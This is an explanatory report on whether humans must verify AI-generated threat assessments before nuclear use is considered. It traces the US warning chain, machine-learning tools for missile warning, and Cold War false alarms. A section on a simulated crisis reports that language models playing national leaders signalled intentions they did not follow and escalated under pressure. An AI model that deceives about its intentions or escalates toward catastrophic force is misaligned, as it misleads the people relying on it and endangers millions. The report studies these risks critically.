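# Human verification of AI-generated threat assessments before nuclear use is considered

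## How does a warning of attack reach the person who can order nuclear use?

Human verification of AI-generated threat assessments is a proposed safeguard for nuclear-armed states. If a machine-learning system produced or substantially shaped a judgement that an attack is under way or coming, a person with the power to reject that judgement would have to check it against evidence before anyone presented nuclear options to a leader who can order their use.

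Requiring a human to verify a warning differs from the more familiar demand that a human, never a machine, decide to launch. A president can make that decision alone and deliberately and still base it on a false report. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, makes much the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He welcomes the growing agreement that AI must not authorise a launch, but thinks it overshadows the harder problem that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in what they have been told.

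A warning of attack reaches the leader as a threat assessment, a judgement of whether an attack is under way, being prepared or absent, and of its likely source, size and targets. It travels through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that carry warnings up and orders down. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that the American NC3 system has 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a system that grew piecemeal over decades under two competing demands. It must always carry out a president's order but never allow a launch that is accidental or that the president has not ordered.

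This section uses the US warning chain as its example because the United States has published more about its chain than other nuclear states have. Even so, the best public descriptions are a 1980 Senate report, a redacted 2011 military instruction and a timeline by a former launch officer. Current procedures are secret and may differ from these accounts.

### Tactical and strategic warning

Tactical warning means that missiles or aircraft are already on their way, which leaves minutes to respond. Strategic warning means that an adversary is preparing to attack, which may leave hours, days or weeks.

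Officials and analysts do not use the term "strategic warning" consistently. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs American nuclear forces, defined it in a 2011 instruction as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", probably from intelligence sources and received minutes to days or more ahead. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, objects that the instruction conflates two different ideas. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, apply the term to the satellites and radars themselves, which mostly supply what this report calls tactical warning.

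Tactical warning starts with a sensor, while strategic warning starts with intelligence about an adversary's forces and intentions. For strategic warning, analysts have to infer a conclusion from scattered evidence. Either kind can lead a president to consider nuclear options. The United States has never adopted a policy of "no first use", and the Congressional Research Service notes in a brief on launch authority that the president could order nuclear use before any nuclear attack had begun.

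### One warning, from satellite to order

If Russia fired land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the hot exhaust about a minute later, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), a former Minuteman launch officer's reconstruction of the whole sequence. The satellites would immediately and automatically send the data to warning teams at several command centres. The system would then compare the heat signature with those of earlier launches.

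Other things on the ground and in the atmosphere give off similar heat. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, explain that the sensors must be sensitive enough to miss no launch without overwhelming their operators with irrelevant detections. The 2011 instruction states that the relationship between detecting real events and issuing false reports is adjustable, but that false reports "can never be eliminated". People therefore make a judgement before any missile is launched, when they choose where to set the threshold. Saltini and colleagues write that the system generates an alert automatically once data cross the preset thresholds. The instruction allows either the sensor system or an operator to release a notification to the command centres.

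A parallel network uses the same satellites to warn US forces abroad of shorter-range missiles. Commanders there accept more false reports in exchange for speed. In peacetime, the crews who feed that network must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which guards against accidental messages. Hayes points out that in a crisis the site commander may cut this to one. This minor procedure belongs to the regional network, not the one that warns the president of an attack on North America, but it shows that a human check can be relaxed as the danger rises.

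The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, judges warnings of an attack on North America. Its crews correlate the reports and work out the characteristics of the event, and its commander validates and assesses them. *Defensive Watch*, an older account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes NORAD's command director contacting sensor sites around the world to establish whether a launch is a valid threat, then telling the other command posts. According to Blair, the NORAD and STRATCOM teams must each rate their confidence that missiles threaten North America as none, medium or high. If the rating is medium or high, the warning goes to the president.

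People assign that confidence level, but software has already assembled much of what they look at. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system collates data from satellites, radars and detectors of nuclear explosions. Saltini and colleagues list automated threat-assessment algorithms among its functions. Computers also predict where the missiles will land.

The main technical protection against error is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two types of sensor that rely on different physics. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine, while a ground radar bounces radio waves off an object in flight. Sunlight that triggers a false alarm in an infrared detector should leave no track on a radar, so the radar provides independent evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the method as part of how the system arrives at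 the assessment it sends to the president.

Combining the data streams can end that independence. In 1980 the infrared satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to four command posts, including NORAD's. NORAD also sent its processed version to the other three, where duty officers could compare it with the direct data. Data from the other radars went only to NORAD, and everyone else received NORAD's analysis of them.

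Accounts also conflict on when the second sensor has to report. Saltini and colleagues write that in the United States an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. In Blair's timeline, the president has already been briefed on the threat and the response options when the northern radars first detect the missiles. Both could be right if confirmation requires two sensors and first notification requires one. The 1980 Senate report fits that reading because it describes satellite data alone starting the evaluation. Radar might report earlier if the missiles came from submarines near the coast. But if Blair's sequence is accurate, the radar result would arrive while the president was already weighing nuclear options, so nobody can assume that dual phenomenology is complete when those options are presented.

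As a warning gains weight, more senior people join the discussion. Hart and Goldwater describe three conferences in use in 1980:

- In a missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts evaluated the data. It ended when NORAD's commander judged that a threat to North America was present or absent.
- A threat assessment conference brought in people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. They examined the nature of the threat and directed first steps to help the forces survive.
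- A missile attack conference brought in the president.

Between January 1979 and the end of June 1980 there were 147 display conferences on possible threats, besides 3,703 routine ones, and four threat assessment conferences. By the time of the senators' report there had never been a missile attack conference. So officers well below the president rejected most of the false warnings. The 2011 instruction calls its meetings National Event and National Threat conferences, so at least the names have changed.

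Blair describes a looser process at the top, in which the Pentagon's command centre dials in whichever advisers it can reach. In both exercises and real events, some fail to join in time, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. STRATCOM's commander then briefs the president on the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends an option. This is the point at which nuclear use is considered, so the proposed check would have to be complete by then.

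Hart and Goldwater advised keeping the officer who determines whether the country is under attack separate from the one responsible for responding, because the tasks call for different considerations and both would arise at a time of extreme tension. They admitted that there had been little or no formal study of the question, though nobody they asked disagreed. The 2011 instruction formally kept the two jobs separate by assigning the assessment of attacks on North America to NORAD's commander, with STRATCOM as a backstop. Blair reports that in practice STRATCOM has become more central to judging the signs of attack and notifying the president, sometimes perhaps by a direct telephone call outside the formal conference. A president might then receive both the warning and advice on how to respond from the same person.

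Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands, when the president has only the assessment to rely on. No rule compels a president to do this. Missiles on submarines could survive a first strike and bombers can leave their bases, so a president can wait. Waiting provides another kind of evidence, because satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions.

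The option has divided specialists for decades. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, records that the physicist and government adviser Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. Critics today point to false warnings during the Cold War and argue that a president who could not launch so fast would have to wait for better information. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders answer that presidents can already choose to wait, and that they and their advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. That defence depends on the ambiguity still being visible when the briefing reaches the president.

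The president can order the use of nuclear weapons without the agreement of Congress or the military. The president picks an option from prepared plans in a briefcase, the "football", and proves his or her identity with personal codes. The Pentagon's command centre then formats and transmits the order, using pre-programmed software that can quickly compose an authenticated message. Submarine, bomber and missile crews authenticate the order before they act. Officers may question whether an order is legal. The codes and authentication steps confirm that the order is genuine, but they do not check whether the warning that prompted it was correct.

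A system with a "human in the loop" cannot act until a person approves. Cortino and Murphy explain the phrase in terms of who decides to apply lethal force, and by that standard the American chain clearly has a human in the loop. It would meet that standard even if the duty officer who reported high confidence had accepted what the display showed without examining the evidence.

### Is this a missile, or is this an attack?

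On the night of 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Such launches were not unusual. But William Odom, a White House military aide, told the national security adviser the next day that one missile's "fan", the area it appeared able to reach, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). NORAD and the Pentagon had convened a threat assessment conference. The launches turned out to be part of Soviet troop training.

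The missiles in the air that night were real, so a second type of sensor would have confirmed them, but it would not have helped anyone determine what the Soviet Union intended.

Whether something is a missile is a question of physics that sensors and software can largely determine. The 2011 instruction adds a step it calls discrimination, which uses features such as location and direction of flight to separate launches that could threaten the United States and its interests from those that could not. It defines a "missile threat" as any missile event that could threaten North America, Hawaii, US forces, national security interests or allies. This definition covers what a missile could hit but not what the people who fired it intended. Neither heat nor a radar track reveals whether the warhead is nuclear.

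Judging whether a detected launch is an attack requires knowledge from outside the sensor network. This includes whether the other side has announced a test or is holding an exercise, whether anyone would begin a nuclear war with so few missiles, and whether a crisis would give them a reason to. The instruction already covers some of this context by putting scheduled launches on US and Canadian test ranges in a separate category, so that crews can recognise them from a timetable. Most of the context can't be listed in advance, because an identical track could look like a stray test in a quiet month and an opening shot during a war. Hayes contrasts the six to 20 missiles that a US warning crew might detect in an uneventful shift with the hundreds a day that recent wars have produced.

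Political context can also mislead, because leaders who already expect an attack will more readily believe a warning of one. In a crisis, the sensor data and the expectation may seem to confirm each other when only the expectation has changed. A person checking an assessment would have to judge the data separately from the expectation. This is harder with strategic warning, because there may be no launch to confirm, and the whole assessment is then a judgement about intent.

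### Russia and China

Russia's system resembles the American one in outline. Saltini and colleagues describe both as vast Cold War networks that link hundreds of installations under a single decision-maker. Russia also watches for launches with satellites and ground radars. Under its published nuclear policy, one condition in which Russia may use nuclear weapons is having reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against itself or its allies. A threat assessment is therefore part of the stated case for nuclear use. According to most accounts, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have command terminals, as the president does. It is not publicly established whether either must agree to a launch.

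The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", in the 1980s to retaliate if a strike killed the leadership or cut it off. According to former Soviet officers and the Western researchers who interviewed them, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that broadcast the firing order to the surviving forces. The United States once had similar broadcast rockets, but Perimeter linked its rockets to sensors that helped judge whether an attack had happened. Some popular accounts leave out the crew and describe a fully automatic machine. Russian officers have said that Perimeter remains in service, but its present design, degree of automation and any use of AI are secret.

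China has a simpler system and, as Saltini and colleagues observe, little Cold War hardware to work around, so it can adopt new technology faster. For decades it kept a small force, most of it believed to be off alert, and planned to absorb a strike before retaliating, which made early warning less important. It still declares that it will not use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military now describe new warning satellites and radars and a move towards an "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. Authority lies with the top leadership of the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission. Beijing has not said publicly how a warning would travel from a satellite to that leadership, or who could reject it on the way.

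## Where does AI enter threat assessment, and how can it be wrong?

Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the software in missile early-warning systems as rule-based AI. Engineers write its rules in advance, so a reviewer can look up which condition the data met. The proposed safeguard concerns machine learning, in which engineers supply many examples and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal values until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and in a large neural network it may be impossible to state. According to Mishra and Reiner, nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they could follow and verify.

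Machine learning can shape a threat assessment in four ways. It can sort sensor tracks into real missiles and false ones, merge data from many sensors into one picture, and predict that an adversary is preparing to attack. Language models can also summarise intelligence and recommend options.

### Sorting sensor tracks

A track is a series of detections that software has joined up as a single moving object. Most of the tracks from infrared satellites are not missiles. Sodders (2023) reports in the US Space Force announcement *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that there are more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, which implies about five real events a month. Hayes's range of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift is far higher, so the two sources must be counting different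 things. John Stengel, a director at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, explained in Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024) that more sensitive satellite sensors pick up more false tracks.

The company has been developing software called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the satellites that watch for launches. Its developers trained the software on archived tracks, both real and false. It measures dozens of features of each new track, including motion, speed and altitude, and estimates in real time whether the object is a missile. According to Sodders, a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks found that the software could cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company page, claims a 70% reduction.

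An 80% cut would considerably reduce the operators' workload, but it would still leave about 240 false tracks for every real one. The claim that the software discarded no real tracks is harder to interpret, because Sodders does not say how many there were. If the mix matched normal operations, only about 83 of the 100,000 tracks would have been real. A system that misses 3.5% of real tracks would still have about a one in 20 chance of catching all 83. If the test included several thousand real tracks, discarding none of them would be much stronger evidence that the software is reliable.

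It is unclear whether the software is now in use. In November 2023 the Space Force expected to accept it for operations by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 (January to March 2025). Reim's Aviation Week article, *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also gave 2025 as the start of operational use. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop seems to have announced that operational use has begun. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still describes it as software that Northrop was developing in 2024 and that could help "if successful".

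Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software rejects. Stengel said that the system would show doubtful tracks to the operator, who would decide. But the Space Force's stated aim was to reduce the number of false events that operators see, and Anita McCorvey, whose team proposed the project, wanted to "minimize what the operator has to read". Operators can overrule the software only if they see the track, so if the software rejects and hides a real missile, no one gets an alert to check.

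### Merging data from many sensors

Merging, or data fusion, means working out which detections from different sensors belong to the same object and combining them into one estimate of what it is and where it is going. The software aligns the detections in time and position, scores the possible matches and updates the estimate as new data arrive. Machine learning can help match detections and recognise objects in images.

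NORAD already uses a tool called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, according to Mishra and Reiner, who draw on a 2021 press report. The data used to sit in separate systems, so NORAD couldn't view it all together. Operators can now assess threats faster.

The Space Force is also replacing the ground system that processes data from its missile-warning satellites with a new one called FORGE. Space Operations Command, the Space Force branch that runs the satellites day to day, accepted the data-processing part of FORGE on 23 September 2025. Sodders reports in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that FORGE will support the squadron responsible for round-the-clock missile warning by early 2027 and will later take in data from ground radars. Space Systems Command, which buys the equipment, credits FORGE with faster detection and better tracking but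 does not mention AI, so the system is not evidence that machine learning has entered missile warning. But FORGE will bring satellite and radar data, the two sources used in dual phenomenology, into one piece of software where a later AI tool could work on both.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, has asked companies to propose a more ambitious system, with bids due by 24 September 2026. Its notice for the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* describes software that would merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. It would attribute events to particular actors and find "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts could not find alone. New data should reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two.

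Some of the requirements would help a human checker. Each output should come with a confidence score, visible reasoning and a record of where its data came from. But the unit also wants the software to pass results directly to other machines. Its alerts should suit an analyst in the loop, a person "on the loop" who supervises and can step in, or a fully automated workflow. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the plan to the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where operators have had to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The notice covers space and missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear warning specifically, though an assessment of incoming missiles could contribute to a nuclear warning.

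*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes one way AI tools could enter nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control aims to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services. The strategy has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and AI is central to the second, in which software organises and analyses incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into this network.

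### Predicting an attack before launch

A system that predicts an attack has to work from signs that appear before any launch, such as movements at a missile base or unusual radio traffic. It learns which combinations of signs preceded past events and estimates how likely the current combination is to lead to the same outcome.

Companies already sell AI predictions to governments. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical magazine article, describes Rhombus Power, a firm with a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decision-making. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises Rhombus, has written that it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US national security apparatus did. A 2024 trade report said that Rhombus also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. AI prediction is thus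 in use for strategic intelligence and could be used in nuclear warning, but none of this establishes that Rhombus's predictions reach the officers who issue those warnings.

According to The New Republic, Rhombus's product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. We can't learn much from that 78% rate without knowing what the predictions were about. Someone who had predicted "no nuclear attack this week" every week since the end of 1945 would have been right every time without providing any useful warning. To judge the system, we need to know how many hostile moves it predicted and how many of its alarms were false. The 7,000 wrong predictions could include both missed hostile moves and false alarms.

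The New Republic article mainly warns about "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles before they leave the ground through cyberattack, sabotage or strikes on launchers. In such an operation, a prediction could prompt an attack on another country's nuclear forces before there is any missile in the air for radar to confirm. The article quotes Shanahan calling the widespread use of AI to monitor other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing".

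### Summarising intelligence and recommending options

A language model generates text in response to text. An intelligence staff could use one to condense hundreds of reports into a page, answer questions about them or draft options for a commander.

Officials have described their plans in broad terms. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, as saying in October 2024 that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". As an example, he said a month later that if a president told him what he wanted done, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He denied that STRATCOM had or would ever have anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*. He wanted AI to speed up work on intelligence products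 and on the status of his own forces.

Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said in 2025 that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3, for example to find the safest route for a message to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command suggested using it to predict maintenance needs and study trends in adversaries' activity. Neither described a language model that would judge whether the country was under attack. That use appears to be under discussion for American nuclear warning but not in service.

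Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara assured the same audience that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Cotton went further in his written statement to the Senate in March 2025, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions (quoted in Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*). Hays says that much of NC3 is only now moving from analogue to digital technology, which gives the military a chance to add AI.

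Analysts disagree about how much priority the Pentagon gives to nuclear AI. Mishra and Reiner see momentum, because the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI, whereas STRATCOM asked in its 2025 statement for data scientists to help bring it into nuclear systems. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote in 2024 on AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat". They said some work continued, such as on NC3 cybersecurity, but the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. It had already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

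AI can enter nuclear warning even if Scharre and Depp are right about the department's priorities, as they probably are. Strategic warning draws on ordinary intelligence analysis, one of the areas where they say AI adoption is moving fastest.

China is also working on using large language models to evaluate threat patterns, according to a February 2026 analysis by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Nazir and Imtiaz do not connect this work to China's missile-warning system.

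### Language models as leaders in a simulated crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a simulated nuclear crisis in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played a national leader rather than assessing threats. In the prompt for one scenario, the model's regime faces an existential threat. Intelligence indicates that an opponent intends to overthrow the government and is preparing an assault on the capital. The model has 20 turns, and defeat would end the nation's independence.

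According to Nazir and Imtiaz, all three models signalled intentions they did not follow, and all three escalated under pressure. None chose accommodation or withdrawal under acute pressure, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Nazir and Imtiaz conclude that the study proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo, the unwritten norm against using nuclear weapons. This conclusion is too strong for a simulation. In the regime scenario, the prompt includes the statement that when the alternative is national annihilation "all options must be considered", which encourages the model to consider nuclear use.

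The simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* tested language models as leaders, not as assessors of warnings. In the regime scenario, the prompt states the threat assessment as a fact, and the model chooses a response. To test a model as an assessor, researchers would give it a mixture of true and false warnings and count how often it told them apart. The simulation's results are a reason for caution about asking a language model to recommend options, but they do not measure how often one would mistake a missile test for an attack.

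### The case for AI in warning

Supporters argue that AI could make nuclear war by mistake less likely. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the argument that AI could reduce both false positives (reports of attacks that are not happening) and false negatives (attacks the system misses). Moving the alarm threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A classifier that better distinguishes missiles from everything else can raise fewer false alarms without missing more missiles. Fewer missed attacks would also strengthen deterrence, because a first strike is more likely to succeed against a country that does not see it coming.

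Agahi adds that AI could help match heat signatures with those of earlier launches, a step the warning system already includes. AI could also look for unusual sensor readings that point to broken equipment, so that operators recognise a fault before they treat it as a threat. Technical failures caused several false alarms, so this might prevent some of the most dangerous errors.

AI might also leave leaders more of the available minutes to think, if software can collect and sort the data in seconds. Operators with fewer false tracks to dismiss can look harder at those that remain. Better analysis could also calm a crisis. The New Republic reports that Rhombus officials claim their system helped ease a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that looked like preparation for nuclear escalation but was not.

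The evidence for these benefits is uneven. The false-track study gives some support to the claim about false alarms, at least for telling missiles from other heat sources. The Rhombus story comes from the company that sells the product. The claims about detecting faulty sensors and giving leaders more time are plausible, but they describe what AI could do. A faster assessment also helps only if it is correct.

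### No attacks to learn from

No country has ever carried out a nuclear missile attack, so the real tracks in the SBIRS records must come from tests, space launches and conventional wars. A system trained on them can learn what a rocket looks like to an infrared satellite, but not what a nuclear attack would look like, with many launches at once and perhaps some of the sensors already destroyed. Predicting a nuclear attack is harder still, because nobody has a record of the weeks before one.

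Developers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, and the Defense Innovation Unit counts the ability to generate or use synthetic data in a bidder's favour. But a simulated attack reflects how its designers expect an attack to look. A model that does well on such data has learned those expectations, and an adversary may behave differently.

A trained system also tends to do worse on data unlike its training data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists this poor generalisation among the risks of military AI, along with drift, a change in performance as real-world conditions change. Stengel acknowledged that Northrop would have to add other countries' new weapons to the training data, which it can do only after someone has observed them. Hypersonic weapons, for example, can manoeuvre and appear dimmer on radar. The United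 States is also adding satellites in lower orbits, whose data will differ from the archive.

A person may recognise that an object is unfamiliar, but a classifier with only two categories, real and false, will put it in one of them unless its designers gave it a way to flag unfamiliar data. Older systems can fail in new conditions too, as in 1983, when Soviet satellites reported sunlight on clouds as missiles. With machine learning, engineers may find it harder to work out afterwards what the system responded to, and so to know which other conditions would cause errors.

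### Deliberate deception

An adversary can try to feed a warning system misleading data. A small, carefully chosen change to the data can make a classifier give the wrong answer even when a person would hardly notice the change, a weakness researchers call adversarial vulnerability. A country planning an attack would want the system to classify its missiles as false tracks, while someone hoping to start a war between two other countries would want it to report missiles that don't exist.

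Neuman wanted to keep a human in the loop because data can be corrupted. He said AI is only as good as the data people feed into it, so a human has to make sure the data are right. But a person who sees only the output of a corrupted system can't tell that the system is corrupted. They need independent evidence from a source the adversary has not also corrupted.

False material can also enter through public channels. Nazir and Imtiaz write that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. They write that the clips spread faster than any intelligence service could verify them. A system that merges video, images and written reports would have to reject such material, and each additional source gives forgers another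 way to introduce it.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. About 90% of the events that a system rates at 90% should turn out to be real. Developers check this by collecting many rated events and counting how many were real. They could do this for the claim that an object is a missile, because satellites detect real missiles every month, but not for the claim that a nuclear attack has begun, because there are no true cases to count.

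Nazir and Imtiaz imagine a senior official who receives an estimate that a launch is 94% probable from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. The official cannot tell whether the number is based on thousands of similar cases or on a pattern new to the model. The number also looks more precise than the ratings of none, medium or high that, according to Blair, warning crews give, but it may be less reliable.

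Merging data can inflate confidence further. Suppose a sensor is 20 times as likely to raise an alarm when a missile is present as when there is none. If two such sensors raise an alarm and their errors are independent, the two alarms together multiply the odds of a missile by 400. If both alarms come from the same faulty data, the second adds no information, and the odds should be multiplied by only 20. Software that treated the alarms as independent would then overstate the odds by a factor of 20.

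### Invented and unlabelled text

Language models can also write fluent statements that nothing in their sources supports. A model might describe a troop movement that never happened. When summarizing a report, it might also change "possible" to "likely" or omit the warning that a source has been wrong before. These errors may be harder to catch, because a reader who has only the summary cannot see them.

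Agahi points to the Iran war of 2026 as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The US military used AI in the war to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The case does not by itself establish that a model was at fault, because an outdated record or a human mistake can also lead to a strike on the wrong building. It does illustrate the harm that can follow when intelligence is not checked well enough.

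A rule that people must verify AI-generated threat assessments works only if they know which assessments are AI-generated. For example, an analyst might ask a language model to summarise a batch of intercepted messages and paste one sentence of the summary into a report. If a second analyst cites that report in a regional summary, a warning officer may read the sentence as the judgement of two experienced people, without knowing that a model wrote it. If another agency used the same model on the same messages, its report would seem to be independent confirmation. There is little public evidence on how often this happens in intelligence work, or whether such text has ever reached a nuclear warning centre.

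AI can influence an assessment that contains no AI-written text. Nazir and Imtiaz give the example of planners who run war games with an AI that finds a pre-emptive strike to be the best move in six out of ten simulations. That figure may affect how the planners judge a real crisis, and no label on a document would reveal its influence. For written assessments, the provenance records that the Defense Innovation Unit wants would help if they stay attached when someone copies a sentence from one report into another.

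## How were false alarms caught before AI?

No publicly known false warning of nuclear attack has come from a machine-learning system, so the evidence on how people catch such warnings comes from older technology. In some false alarms, the satellites and radars correctly detected nothing, but a computer further along the warning chain displayed an attack. In others, a sensor detected something real, and the system or its operators mistook it for an attacking missile.

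### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass missile raid, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software simulating a Soviet attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers, had somehow crossed into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

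Defense Secretary Harold Brown described how officers checked the warning in a secret memo to President Carter, preserved with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites were working normally but had detected none of the launches shown on NORAD's display. The radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles either. The deputy director for operations at the Pentagon's command centre convened a threat assessment conference, which rejected the warning less than six minutes after the alarm began. Nobody convened the missile attack conference that would have brought in the president.

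*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a false alarm in which the pattern on the screen resembled an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The pattern alone would not have revealed the error. Officers rejected the alarm because they could compare it with data that had not passed through the same computer.

Some forces had already reacted. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown wrote in his memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but he wrote the memo within two weeks of the event and freely admitted other mistakes.

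In a message quoted in a footnote to Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained that neither Carter nor Brown had reportedly been told of the alarm. In any system of checks, officers who reject a false warning early spare the president a dangerous decision, but they also make a judgement about nuclear attack that the president may not hear of until later.

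### A faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a chip in the equipment that prepared them began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

The first false display, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon rose to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, where staff had no sign of a launch. According to the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines in less than two minutes. Twelve minutes after the missiles first appeared on SAC's screen that morning, the Pentagon's screen also began to show 200 missiles. It then showed 220 land-based missiles that had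 supposedly already landed.

The false numbers never appeared on NORAD's own warning screen. NORAD's staff also had no way to see what their equipment was sending to everyone else, so they could not immediately find the source.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts rejected the warning because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts had different numbers. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the appropriate people recognised the error within two to three minutes.

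Ending the response took much longer. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, and it ended 32 minutes after the first false display. Convening it also triggered a routine precaution at Pacific Command, whose airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. A check can therefore cause military movements that an adversary might detect without knowing the reason.

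Engineers installed software to catch a repeat of the fault, but it did not prevent another false warning on 6 June. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the warning appeared. Budura's NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), lists features common to all three alarms, including sudden large counts and different figures at different command posts. NORAD then added a screen showing what it was transmitting. SAC required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

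One of the best-known stories from these years has an uncertain date. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. and told of 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive places the call to Brzezinski in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits a 3 a.m. call. Brown did not mention the call in his November memo or his first June memo, so it is unclear how close either alarm came to reaching the president.

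### A falling rocket body and "high confidence"

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the US West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile. Its predicted impact point was 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that procedure called for the Pentagon's duty officer to bring Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs into the call. The officer considered doing so but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing.

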